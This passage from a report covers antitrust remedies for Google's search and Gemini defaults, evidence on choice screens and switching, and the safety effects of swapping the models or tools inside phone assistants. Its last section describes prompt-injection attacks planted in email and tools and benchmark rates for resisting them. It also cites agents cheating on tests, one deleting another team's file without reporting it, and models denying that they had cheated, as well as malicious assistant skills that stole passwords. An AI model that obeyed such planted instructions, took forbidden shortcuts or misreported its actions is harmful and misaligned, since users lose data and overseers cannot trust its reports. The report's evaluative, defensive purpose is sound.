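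Cooper and colleagues propose a compromise called "Pay for Half", under which Google could pay for defaults on only a fraction of consumer devices. Phone makers would keep part of that income and could sell the remaining defaults to other companies. This would address the judge's concern about lost revenue better than a complete ban on payments, and it would guarantee rivals some space on new phones, which the current order doesn't do.

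### The appeals

Google wants the appeals court in Washington to overturn the finding that it broke the law. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October that Google argues, "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." Google says that Apple and Mozilla chose the best search engine, and that the contracts weren't exclusive because both companies could still promote rivals in other ways. The Justice Department relies on the same court's 2001 judgment against Microsoft, which treated some agreements as exclusive even though they left rivals other, less effective ways to reach users. If Google wins on this point, the restrictions on Gemini contracts will almost certainly be overturned too.

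The government has appealed against the judge's refusal to ban payments. It relies on a 1961 Supreme Court decision about the chemical company du Pont, which had unlawfully acquired shares in another company. A lower court had refused to make du Pont sell them because innocent shareholders would suffer. The Supreme Court held that judges must make sure a remedy is effective, and may consider such hardship only when choosing between effective remedies.

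According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Judge Mehta never decided whether competition could recover without a payment ban. His opinion supports this complaint, since he wrote that continued payments would leave "in place the very forces" that had kept the market frozen. The department adds that the money still discourages Apple from building a search engine, whether or not the contract is exclusive. Even if the government wins its appeal, payments won't stop immediately, because it has asked the appeals court to send the question back under the correct legal test, and the judge could still decide that a ban isn't necessary.

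State enforcers also want Google banned from paying to be the default. They argue that without a ban, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

The government is no longer trying to make Google sell Chrome. The Justice Department's October brief states that the plaintiffs are not appealing the court's refusal to order a sale. However, some press accounts list a sale among the government's demands, as does *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026), a 5 August press release from the American Economic Liberties Project. The group, which campaigns against monopolies, itself wants the court to order a sale.

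The group argues that Google is already using its search profits to win the market for AI. It says Gemini's share of consumer chatbot use rose from 7% in December 2024 to nearly 30% by August 2026. The Gemini app had 950 million monthly users, almost as many as ChatGPT's 1 billion. Google has also paid Samsung "enormous sums" to make Gemini the default assistant on Galaxy phones.

Defaults didn't necessarily cause this growth. Google also improved its models during that time and promoted Gemini in its own products, which it can do without paying anyone. The group also mentions Apple's agreement to use Gemini in Siri, but the rebuilt Siri reached the public only in September, after these figures appeared. Isolating the effect of the payments would require comparing similar phones with and without Gemini as the default. The group has stronger evidence about search itself. It says the new restrictions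 have applied since February 2026 and that Google's share of the American market shows no sign of shrinking. But that is only a few months, and the judge expected the data-sharing order to take years to have much effect.

Many companies with money at stake have filed briefs, including Apple, Samsung and Mozilla, which receive the payments, and OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo, which compete with Google. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, but the court had not scheduled one when the Justice Department filed its brief on 21 October. The American Economic Liberties Project expected the hearing in early 2027. Google and the government are also arguing in the lower court over how to carry out the existing order. Google says the enforcers' proposed measures go beyond what the judge intended,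 according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### What carries over from search to assistants

The American order gives device makers more freedom but gives users no right to swap anything. Samsung may replace Gemini with another assistant on its next phone, or keep Gemini and accept Google's money. If a buyer prefers a different assistant from the one Samsung chose, the order doesn't entitle that assistant to the access Gemini has. Nor does it require Apple to let users replace Siri or the model behind it. The EU's Android decision, by contrast, gives rival assistants access to the phone but lets phone makers keep selling the default position.

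The evidence from search is most relevant to the button and the wake word. Like the search bar, they are the easiest way to reach a service, and a button usually opens only one assistant. Many people will probably use the assistant the button opens, especially if they don't care much which one they use. Google can also outbid smaller companies for these defaults, as it did in search, and its payments to Samsung suggest it considers them valuable.

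A search engine works equally well however the user reaches it. Someone who types Bing's address gets the same results as someone who finds Bing preset in her browser. But a rival assistant opened as an ordinary app may lack the access that the phone's own assistant has. If few people use rival assistants on phones, that could be because of the default or because the rivals can't do the job. A ban on payments for default placement would address only the first cause.

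The most important defaults for assistants may also involve no payment. Apple puts its own assistant, Siri, on its phones, and Google does the same with Gemini on its Pixel phones. The judge's order restricts Google's agreements with other companies, so it prohibits neither arrangement. For Siri, Apple agreed to pay Google $1 billion for Gemini, according to the American Economic Liberties Project, whereas Google pays Apple an estimated $20 billion a year for search. The group suspects that the search payment in effect subsidises Apple's choice of Gemini, but it offers no direct evidence.

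ChatGPT is the best evidence that defaults matter less for AI than they did for search. It reached a billion users mainly through its own app and website, whereas the search engine Neeva failed partly because it couldn't get default placement. People evidently will seek out a chatbot they want, but it is much less certain that they will do the same for an assistant that handles their mail and messages, because few phones have yet let them choose between two capable of doing so.

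Users also lose very little by changing search engines, whereas someone who leaves an assistant may lose the history it has built up. So the default on a new phone may matter more for assistants in the long run, even if many people would choose a different assistant on the first day.

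## Whether choice screens and easier switching change what people use

Every phone needs some default, but a regulator can require a choice screen that lets the user pick it. Europeans have seen choice screens for browsers or search engines since 2010. In some cases usage barely changed, and in one case the use of a browser more than doubled.

Microsoft showed the first choice screen, a "ballot" of rival browsers that it offered European users of Windows from 2010 to 2014 to settle a case with the European Commission. The Commission said people had downloaded 84 million browsers through it by November 2010. But Chrome was also gaining on Microsoft's Internet Explorer in countries without a ballot, so many of those people might have switched anyway. A technical error provided better evidence. It kept the ballot off one version of Windows between May 2011 and July 2012, which affected about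 15 million users. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated that it lost 6 to 9 million downloads as a result. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million. The error lasted 14 months, which suggests that nobody was regularly checking whether the ballot appeared.

### Search engines on Android phones

Google introduced a choice screen for search engines in March 2020, after the Commission's Android decision. It appeared only during the setup of new Android phones and tablets in the UK and the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Users chose between Google and three other search engines. Their choice powered the search box on the home screen and became the default in Chrome.

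The three rivals had to buy their places in a quarterly auction that Google held in each country. Search engines bid an amount per user, and the three highest bidders appeared on the screen and paid Google the fourth-highest bid each time someone selected them. This favoured companies that made a lot of money from each user over those that collected little data or supported social causes. After DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and others protested, Google made the places free in September 2021 and lengthened the list to 12, with the five most popular search engines in each country at the top.

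In *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025) compared this screen with measures in Russia and Turkey. They estimated each effect by comparing the change in Google's share of mobile searches with the change in other countries over the same period. The shares below are averages for the 18 months before and after each measure, from the 2023 version of their paper. The estimated effects come from the published version.

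| Place | What changed | Who was affected | Google's share before and after | Estimated fall due to the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEA | A choice screen, from 2020 | Buyers of new Android devices | 98.5% to 98.2% | Less than 1 percentage point |
| Russia | A choice screen, from 2017 | All Android users | 67.1% to 58.0% | More than 10 points |
| Turkey | Phone makers could pick another default, from 2019 | Buyers of new Android phones | 96.8% to 86.5% | More than 10 points |

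Limited reach explains more of the poor result in the EEA than the auction does. According to the study's online appendix, making the places free had no significant effect, although Google's largest rival in each country then always appeared on the screen. In Russia, people who already owned an Android phone saw the screen after a system update, whereas most Europeans never saw theirs. But even if every Android user in the EEA had seen it, Google's share would have fallen by only about 3 points, according to an estimate in the 2023 version.

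The other difference is that Yandex already had 31% of mobile searches in Russia, where the screen offered only Google, Yandex and Mail.ru. Russians were choosing between two products they knew well, whereas most people in the EEA had never used any of Google's rivals.

In Turkey, which had no choice screen, the competition authority made Google change its contracts so that phone makers could choose another search engine, and Huawei made Yandex the default on its phones. This suggests that changing the default can achieve more than asking users to choose. However, around the same time, Google withdrew its shopping comparison service from Turkey and Yandex expanded there, so the new contracts may not account for the whole effect.

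Earlier predictions of a choice screen's effect were much higher. In 2020, DuckDuckGo tested a menu of search engines on 12,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. It concluded that the menu could cut Google's mobile share by 16% to 22%, according to Axios' *Google rival's study urges letting mobile users pick search defaults* (2020). DuckDuckGo had an interest in a high estimate, and its test measured what people picked in a survey, which is easier to change than what they use every day.

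### Browsers under the Digital Markets Act

Since March 2024, the DMA has required Apple and Google to show a choice screen for browsers. On iPhones, it appeared when someone first opened Safari after a system update, so it reached people who already owned an iPhone. But on Android, it appeared mainly when someone set up a new or reset device, and only if Chrome was the default.

In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) compared the number of daily Firefox users in the 27 EU countries with the number in 43 other countries. From the fifteenth month onwards, Firefox had 113% more users on Apple's devices than it would have had without choice screens, and 12% more on Android. The increase was probably smaller on Android largely because few Android users saw the screen. Akesson and colleagues estimate that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68%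 among those who did, though this relies on rough assumptions about how often people buy phones and how many Samsung phones showed the screen.

Apple's redesign seems to have helped too. The first version had a "Not Now" button that left Safari in place. In December 2024, with iOS 18.2, Apple removed the button and made users scroll through the whole list before choosing. It also replaced Safari with the newly downloaded browser in the row of apps at the bottom of the home screen, and showed the choice screen again to people who still had Safari as their default. The estimated gain for Firefox rose from about 59% in the tenth month, when the redesign came out, to 98% in the thirteenth. It's unclear from the data how much of that increase came from the new design and how much from asking people a second time.

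The Commission closed its investigation of the original screen in April 2025. Its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) says Apple made the screen smoother to use and other defaults easier to change.

Other browser makers also reported gains. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a review of the DMA, cites a 250% rise in new users for Aloha and a 164% rise in new EU users for Opera on iPhones. Both companies published these figures within weeks of the launch, and someone who tried Opera for a day and went back to Safari would still count as a new user. The Firefox figures are stronger evidence because they measure daily use over almost two years, but Mozilla supplied the data and employs two of the researchers.

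These numbers don't show how much Safari or Chrome lost. Firefox averaged about 870,000 daily users on Apple's mobile devices in the whole EU between 2022 and 2025, so that number could double without Apple losing many users. The browser results are therefore more similar to the search results than they look. Bing's share of mobile searches in the EEA grew by more than a third after the 2020 screen, but only from 0.30% to 0.41%, and it also rose a little in other countries. A choice screen can matter a lot to a small company while barely changing the market. The Commission calls the impact of this part of the DMA "not yet fully observable".

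### Why people choose what they already have

People may keep a default because they never think about it, because changing it is a nuisance, or because they like it. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to tell these reasons apart. In spring 2024, they recruited 2,354 Americans who searched on a desktop or laptop. A browser extension recorded their searches from two weeks before the experiment until two months after it began. The results cover the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension to the end. At the start, 96% of them used Google.

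Allcott and colleagues assigned the Google users to groups at random:

| Group | What they asked people to do | Bing's share of searches near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Say which search engine they wanted as the default, then set it | 2.5% |
| Paid trial | Use Bing for two weeks for $1, $10 or $25, then choose again | 22% |
| Changed default | Make Bing the default for two days for $10, with no reminder afterwards | About 40% |

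The active-choice group went through something very like a choice screen, with instructions for changing the setting, and only 1.2% switched to Bing. The rest stayed with Google because they believed it was better. The experiment had removed inattention and the nuisance of changing a setting as reasons to stay.

The people in the paid trial faced the same choice, but after two weeks with Bing. A third of those who had switched for $10 stayed with it. When Allcott and colleagues asked people why they had stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it (they could give both reasons). The experiment can't fully separate learning about Bing's quality from forming a habit.

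The third group shows the effect of inattention. Its members weren't asked to choose again, and far more of them ended up with Bing. In the exit survey, 42% of those still using Bing said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, while 38% said they wanted to keep it. On the fourteenth day, Bing had 44% of the whole group's searches, close to the 42% it kept when Mozilla switched a set of Firefox users to it in a 2016 experiment.

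Many people do prefer Google. Before the trial, 61% of its users said it was a lot better than Bing, and the group offered $25 to use Bing still did about a quarter of its searches on Google. But offering just $1 raised Bing's share to 31%, so a large minority hardly care which search engine they use.

Allcott and colleagues put all of this into a formula for the share of people who use something other than their default. In slightly simplified notation, it is

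share = (1 − φ) × S(q − c)

Here φ is the fraction of people who never pay attention, and c is the cost of switching. The term q is how much better people believe the alternative to be, and it is negative if they think it is worse. S turns the result into the fraction of attentive people who would switch, given how much their tastes differ. The estimates from the experiment are 34% for φ and close to zero for c. A choice screen can set φ and c to zero, but it doesn't change q. Trying a product changes what people believe about its quality, but reading its name on a list teaches them almost nothing.

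Google users in the trial badly underestimated Bing. For some of them, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page, putting the worst at the top. After using this version, they rated the relevance of Bing's links roughly as they had before they tried it, so they had expected Bing's results to be about as bad as the reversed ones.

Allcott and colleagues then used the model to simulate several policies for American desktop computers. Choice screens in Chrome would add 1.3 points to Bing's share. Making Bing the default in every browser would add 39 points, but it would leave the average person worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would stay on Bing. The best policy was to make Bing the default at first and show a choice screen later. This would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off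 as before.

These are predictions for search on desktop computers, based on people who take online surveys for money and may be unusually willing to switch for $10. Bing supplied some of the data, and three of the five economists had worked at Microsoft's research arm, though a fourth had consulted for Google. In *Competition by Design*, Kandula, Cohney and Mayer (2026) describe a similar experiment on iPhones. One group gets a list of search engines with Google last, and another gets a list without Google. They had not yet published results when they described the design.

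Some economists doubt that more choice screens would help smaller companies. *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* argues that choice screens benefit users in the short run, but deprive the weaker company of the scale and data it needs to improve. According to *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, a default that covers a small share of users can help a lagging company enter a market, so abolishing all defaults may be unwise. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues supports these doubts to some extent. When they made Bing users choose, 14% moved to Google, so a screen on every computer might make Google larger.

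### What the screen looks like

*Can browser choice screens be effective?* (Akesson, Luca and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment on the design of the screens, commissioned by Mozilla. In it, 12,000 people in Germany, Spain and Poland set up a simulated Samsung phone or Windows computer. One group got a preset browser. The others saw choice screens that differed in how much explanation they included, how many browsers they listed and when they appeared.

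The timing of the choice screen mattered most. When it appeared during setup, 11% of people chose the browser that came with the device, compared with 19% when it appeared only after they had clicked on that browser. Moving that browser from first to fourth place on the screen cut its selection rate by 38%, while Chrome's fell by only 11%, presumably because people looked for it. Adding descriptions and ratings lowered the combined share of Chrome, Edge and Samsung's browser only from 73% to 70%.

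People liked having the choice. Of those who picked a browser, 98% expected to keep it, compared with fewer than half of those who got a preset one. But the experiment measured intentions on an imaginary phone, and Kandula and colleagues criticise it for that. In the later Firefox data, reaching people who already owned their phones evidently mattered more than choosing the ideal moment. Apple shows its screen when people open Safari, which was the worse moment in the experiment, but Firefox still gained far more on iPhones than on Android.

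### A choice screen for assistants

In *preset defaults*, Bhargava, Kramer and Wipusinawan (2025) expect the next disputes over defaults to be about language models and chatbots. The DMA's rules on choice screens already cover virtual assistants, but they apply to an assistant only once the Commission designates it.

A choice screen on a phone should ask which assistant the button opens. People recognise names such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and the assistant they choose will plan their tasks and keep their history. Choosing a model would be much harder, because suppliers replace models every few months and most people have no basis for comparing them. People know even less about search services, since they may never learn which one supplied a fact. The model and search choices belong in the settings, where people who care about them can find them.

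Experience with search suggests that a list of names alone would change little. An assistant is also harder to judge from a list than a search engine. The user in the flight example needs to know whether the assistant finds the right email and texts the right person, and she can learn that only by using it for a while. A better design would ask her to choose during setup and again a few weeks later, after she has had time to try another assistant. Android will make such trials easier once Google lets several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

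A user trying a new assistant also has to connect her mailbox and contacts to a company she may reject two weeks later, which trying Bing didn't require. Because the assistant can send messages in her name, she should choose which one to try. Making a random rival the default for everyone, as in the simulation, would be hard to defend.

The choice screen also shouldn't come before rivals have equal access to the phone, because trials help a rival only if its product works. Until Google opens Android's features to rivals in 2027, someone who picks Claude for the button may find that it can't text her sister. She would go back to Gemini and might not try again.

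One reason to expect choice screens to have more effect on assistants than on search is that hundreds of millions of people already use ChatGPT and would recognize it on the list, much as Russians recognized Yandex. Decarolis and colleagues found that search engines with more local recognition were more likely to gain from a screen. ChatGPT would probably do well, and Gemini might do well on iPhones. A small European assistant that few people had heard of would have a much harder time.

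### What people lose when they leave

After a year of use, an assistant may have a record of which airline a user prefers, how she likes her messages worded and who her sister is. If she switches to another assistant, she loses that record unless she can transfer it.

Conversations are the easiest part to move. ChatGPT, for example, lets users download their history as a file. But the new assistant has to be able to read the file and find the few useful facts in thousands of pages. Anthropic added a more direct method to Claude in October 2025. The user asks her old assistant to write out everything it remembers about her and pastes the answer into Claude. This takes a few minutes, and she can delete anything she doesn't want to pass on. But the old assistant may leave things out, and she can't easily check. She also has to reconnect her mailbox, calendar and other services.

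Article 6(9) of the DMA goes further for the services it covers. Gatekeepers must let users move their data free of charge, continuously and in real time, and users can authorise another company to collect it for them. Google now lets people arrange daily, weekly or monthly transfers with a single request. A company called Fabric uses such transfers to turn people's data into background information they can share with AI agents. This could spare people much of the work of teaching a new assistant about themselves, even if the old assistant's maker did nothing to help.

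But the Commission has not designated any assistant, so this duty doesn't clearly cover an assistant's memory. The EU's general privacy law gives people a weaker right to move their data, but it applies to every company. Regulators have interpreted it as covering what a person provided, but not what a company inferred from it. A user could demand her old messages to the assistant, but perhaps not its inference that she hates early flights, even though that may be the most useful thing it has stored.

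Few people have used the DMA's tools so far. The Commission cites "thousands" of users, in a union of some 450 million people, and about 40 outside companies connected to the gatekeepers' systems. Tools that people encounter when they switch seem more promising. Apple now lets iPhone users import their Safari history, bookmarks and passwords into another browser. Apple and Google have also built a tool that moves messages, photos, passwords and app data between iPhones and Android phones, and a test version came out in December 2025. Either kind of transfer could also include an assistant's memory.

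In *Regulating Online Search in the EU*, Decarolis and Li conclude from a theoretical model that choice screens work better alongside rules on moving data and on the quality of search engines. Nobody has measured this for assistants, but it is plausible, because people who can bring their history with them have less to lose by trying a new assistant.

### How many people use several chatbots or switch models

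Someone who already uses two chatbots has in effect already tried an alternative. ChatGPT and Gemini each have about a billion monthly users, so many people probably use both, but the companies' totals don't show how many. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, only 6.6% of participants made more than a tenth of their searches on an engine other than their default. Chatbot users may split their use more, since they can keep several apps on one phone and open whichever they like.

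Businesses can change model suppliers fairly easily, yet few do. In a July 2025 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, 11% of companies had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo invests in Anthropic. The survey covered people who build software with these models, who should be more willing to switch than ordinary phone owners.

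Until August 2025, ChatGPT subscribers picked from a menu of models that included "reasoning" models, which take longer and do better on hard problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that only 7% of subscribers to the Plus plan had used one on a typical day. The share rose to 24% when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and let software choose the model for each request. Most subscribers had apparently left the menu alone, even though they were paying for the better models.

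A few users cared intensely about which model they used. When OpenAI removed the older GPT-4o at the same time, their protests led the company to bring it back for subscribers within days. OpenAI said that by January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and it removed the model from ChatGPT the following month. That figure understates interest because it counts free users, who couldn't select GPT-4o. Still, a menu of models inside Siri would probably get little use, though the people who did use it would complain if Apple removed one of the models.

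## Whether a swapped model or tool makes an assistant less safe

If Siri offered a menu of models, the few people who used it would be replacing the part that reads their mail and decides what to send. The change might make their assistant more dangerous or safer, depending on how the new model behaves and which of the old safeguards still work.

### Where the safeguards are

Suppose the airline's email in the flight example contains a prompt injection that tells the assistant to send the booking details to a stranger. Safeguards in four places could prevent the assistant from sending them.

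The model may have learned in training to ignore instructions that arrive in an email. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company trained one model to attack its others so it could find and fix weaknesses before release.

The supplier may also run filters, separate programs that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Filters also block harmless requests. Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 that it would accept some of these mistakes for the sake of caution.

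The orchestrator may instruct the model to ask the user before it sends anything to a new contact. It may also have a confirmation step, in which ordinary code holds the message until the user taps a button. The user may not notice the difference, but a model can disregard the instruction, whereas the confirmation step works the same way with every model.

Finally, the operating system's permissions determine whether the assistant can read the mail or send messages at all.

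| Safeguard | New model in the same assistant | New tool in the same assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Lost; the new model brings its own | Stays, but needs a new test with the tool | Lost, unless the new assistant uses the same model |
| The supplier's filters | Lost; the new supplier may have others | Stay | May change, even with the same model |
| The orchestrator's instructions | Stay, but need a new test | Stay, but may not mention the tool | Lost |
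| Confirmations in the orchestrator's code | Stay | Stay, if they cover the tool | Lost |
| The operating system's permissions | Stay | Stay on the phone, but don't reach the tool's servers | Stay, but the user has to grant new ones |

Someone who runs a downloaded model at home has no supplier's filters unless she installs some herself. Replacing the whole assistant removes the most safeguards. The operating system still enforces its permissions, but they are only as strict as the user makes them.

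Instructions are the easiest safeguard to overestimate, because even models from the same supplier can respond differently to the same text. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, has sections on how the model handles approvals and on what to do with instructions written for earlier models. With a new model, an assistant that used to ask before sending a message might ask constantly or hardly ever. For the same reason, Apple has to repeat its tests whenever it updates its own models, even though no user has swapped anything.

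### How far models differ

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often models cheat when they work as agents. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the worst of the 20 models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%.

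The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team still needed and didn't report it. A personal assistant that behaved the same way might make room on a phone by deleting the only copy of someone's videos.

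These scenarios give a model an opportunity to cheat, so the rates are probably much higher than in everyday use. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which all five leading models also took forbidden shortcuts in cybersecurity tasks. When the testers asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. A user therefore can't rely on her assistant to tell her whether it cheated.

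Models differ at least as much in how well they resist prompt injection. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives 22 models the same office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with malicious instructions planted in the material:

| Model | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% |
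| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |

PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from alarming results, but it has no obvious reason to favour one model over another. Differences of a few points mean little because the margin of error is up to about seven points either way.

A swap can improve safety. Moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would cut the attacker's success rate by more than three quarters, but a user who has to keep the model that came with her phone must wait for the platform owner to switch it. A newer model isn't always safer, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro did considerably worse than Kimi K3, by more than the margins of error can explain.

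Neither the company that made a model nor the model's general ability is a reliable guide to its safety. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting PromptArmor's attacks, while two other versions of Gemini 4 cheated far more in Gray Swan's test than OpenAI's newest models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak link between how well models answer difficult science questions and how well they resist attacks.

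The results come from a public competition, apparently the one in the study Apple cited in May, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, which makes the test harder for the models than most real attacks. In most scenarios, the attackers also had to keep the assistant's final answer from revealing the attack. For example, a user asks for her urgent emails, and a planted instruction makes the assistant mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If she had recently switched models, she would have no reason to suspect the new one.

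Refusing harmful requests is a different skill. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. But *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the network company Cisco, found that models rank differently when the attacker keeps up a conversation instead of sending one message.

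Most users want a model that resists prompt injection. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the model that refuses least, but he can already use that model in its own app. Letting him put it inside Siri therefore adds little danger, except for crimes that require access to a phone's messages or contacts.

An upgrade can also improve one of these skills and harm the other. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the new model matched or beat Opus 5 on every reported test of prompt injection, but it refused malicious requests to agents less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic ran those refusal tests without the safeguards it adds in its products, so its customers should be better protected than the results suggest. A company that puts the model in its own assistant has to find out which of those safeguards it gets.

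### Whether a test result carries over to another assistant

Each of these scores comes from a model running inside particular software. If the scores carried over to other software, Apple could look up a model's results before letting users choose it for Siri. Several studies in 2026 tested whether they do by running the same models in different open-source assistants, and the scores often changed a great deal.

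Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, wrote 128 cases in which a user asks for something harmless and a file, message or web page contains a malicious instruction. They ran four models in each of three assistants, OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes, and repeated every case three times. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded:

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
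|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

GLM-5.2 was more than four times as easy to attack in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. It was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two assistants. Bai and colleagues suspect that the assistants differ in how they tell the model where text came from and what the user has authorised. In one case, GLM-5.2 gave away passwords in OpenClaw but refused the corresponding request in Nanobot.

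*AgentCanary* (2026) reports a similar experiment with eight models in OpenClaw, Hermes and a third assistant, NanoClaw. The three assistants had almost the same average security score, but individual models' scores differed by up to 15 points out of 100 between assistants. As in the experiment by Bai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse in Hermes than in OpenClaw, and a GLM model did better. Since two separate groups found this pattern, it is unlikely to be an accident of one test.

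A model's own score is still useful, because the model affected safety more than the assistant did in the table above. Changing the model within one assistant moved the attack rate by 43 to 51 points between the best and the worst, while changing the assistant around one model moved it by 16 to 42 points. Kimi K2.6 was the easiest model to attack in all three assistants. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites an experiment with the opposite result, in which the design of the software around the model affected safety more than the model did across 750 tasks for agents such as robots. A very bad score elsewhere is therefore a good reason to keep a model out of Siri, but a good score doesn't prove that the model will be safe there.

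Nobody has published such a comparison for Siri or Gemini. Open-source assistants give a model wide access to a computer, while phones restrict a model's access much more, so attack rates on a phone could be far lower. But the choice of model might still change those rates by a similar factor.

Users are also unlikely to notice an unsafe combination of model and tools. In 59% of runs in OpenClaw, the assistant finished the user's task but also carried out the attack or left lasting traces of it. Someone who tries a new model for a week and finds that it does everything she asks has therefore learned very little about its safety.

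### What a new tool can bring in

The model reads a tool's description when it plans a task and the tool's results afterwards, and either can contain a prompt injection. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on assistants that call tools, compared with 3.1% for assistants that operate a screen and 2.5% for those that write code. A replacement search service can supply bad text too, but a malicious tool may also run its own code on the user's computer.

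The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes tools easy to exchange partly because it requires little of them. Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, counted 275 rules in the version of June 2025, of which only 59 apply to everyone without conditions. The developers of the ten official toolkits for building MCP software left out different optional rules. For example, a server should send a notice when its list of tools changes. The toolkit for the TypeScript programming language did this, but the one for Python didn't. Without the notice, a user might approve a harmless tool, and its maker could later change the description without the assistant noticing.

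Yang and colleagues identified 1,265 potential risks in the ten toolkits and reported a sample of 26 to the maintainers, who acknowledged 20. The total is a poor estimate of how many attacks are possible, because the automated analysis marked all but five of the omissions it found as exploitable, and about 14% of those omissions were false alarms. But the acknowledged reports show that some of the faults are real. They affect software that many tools share, so a user could replace one mail tool with another and still have the same fault.

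Malicious add-ons have already done damage. OpenClaw users can extend their assistant with skills, which are written instructions for doing a new job, often by running commands or using passwords. Anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill in the public registry. By 5 February 2026, security researchers had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). These skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives a lower count, probably from a different stage of the investigation. It reports 335 malicious skills among more than 5,700, or about one in 17.

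High download counts and ratings did not show that a skill was safe, because the attackers had inflated these figures for their own skills. *After the Party* (2026), a study of the registry during the first half of the year, concludes that nobody should judge skills by such simple data or by a single security scanner's score. It also finds that the most popular tenth of skills received 47% of all downloads. Careful review of a small part of the registry could therefore protect a large share of users, if the reviewers had trustworthy download figures.

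Tools can also fail when nobody attacks them. A major rewrite of OpenClaw broke many existing skills at once because the project had no system for telling developers which version of the interface a skill needed. A user who relies on a skill for reminders might learn of the failure only when she misses an appointment. So when either the assistant or a tool changes, the other needs a new test.

### A thousand tasks

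Suppose a user gives her assistant 1,000 tasks. One model does something harmful in 1% of them and another does so in 8%. These rates are close to the cheating rates of GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon, though everyday tasks should cause less trouble than Gray Swan's scenarios. Suppose also that the operating system asks the user to confirm risky actions, and that this stops 80% of the harmful ones. That figure is an assumption, so the table includes a second one:

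| | No confirmation | Confirmation stops 80% | Confirmation stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that misbehaves in 1% of tasks | 10 harmful acts | 2 | 1 |
| Model that misbehaves in 8% of tasks | 80 harmful acts | 16 | 8 |

If the confirmation stops 80% of harmful acts, the choice of model matters slightly more than the confirmation. The riskier model with the confirmation causes 16 harmful acts, and the safer model without it causes 10. If the confirmation stops 90%, it matters more than the choice of model, because the riskier model then causes only 8.

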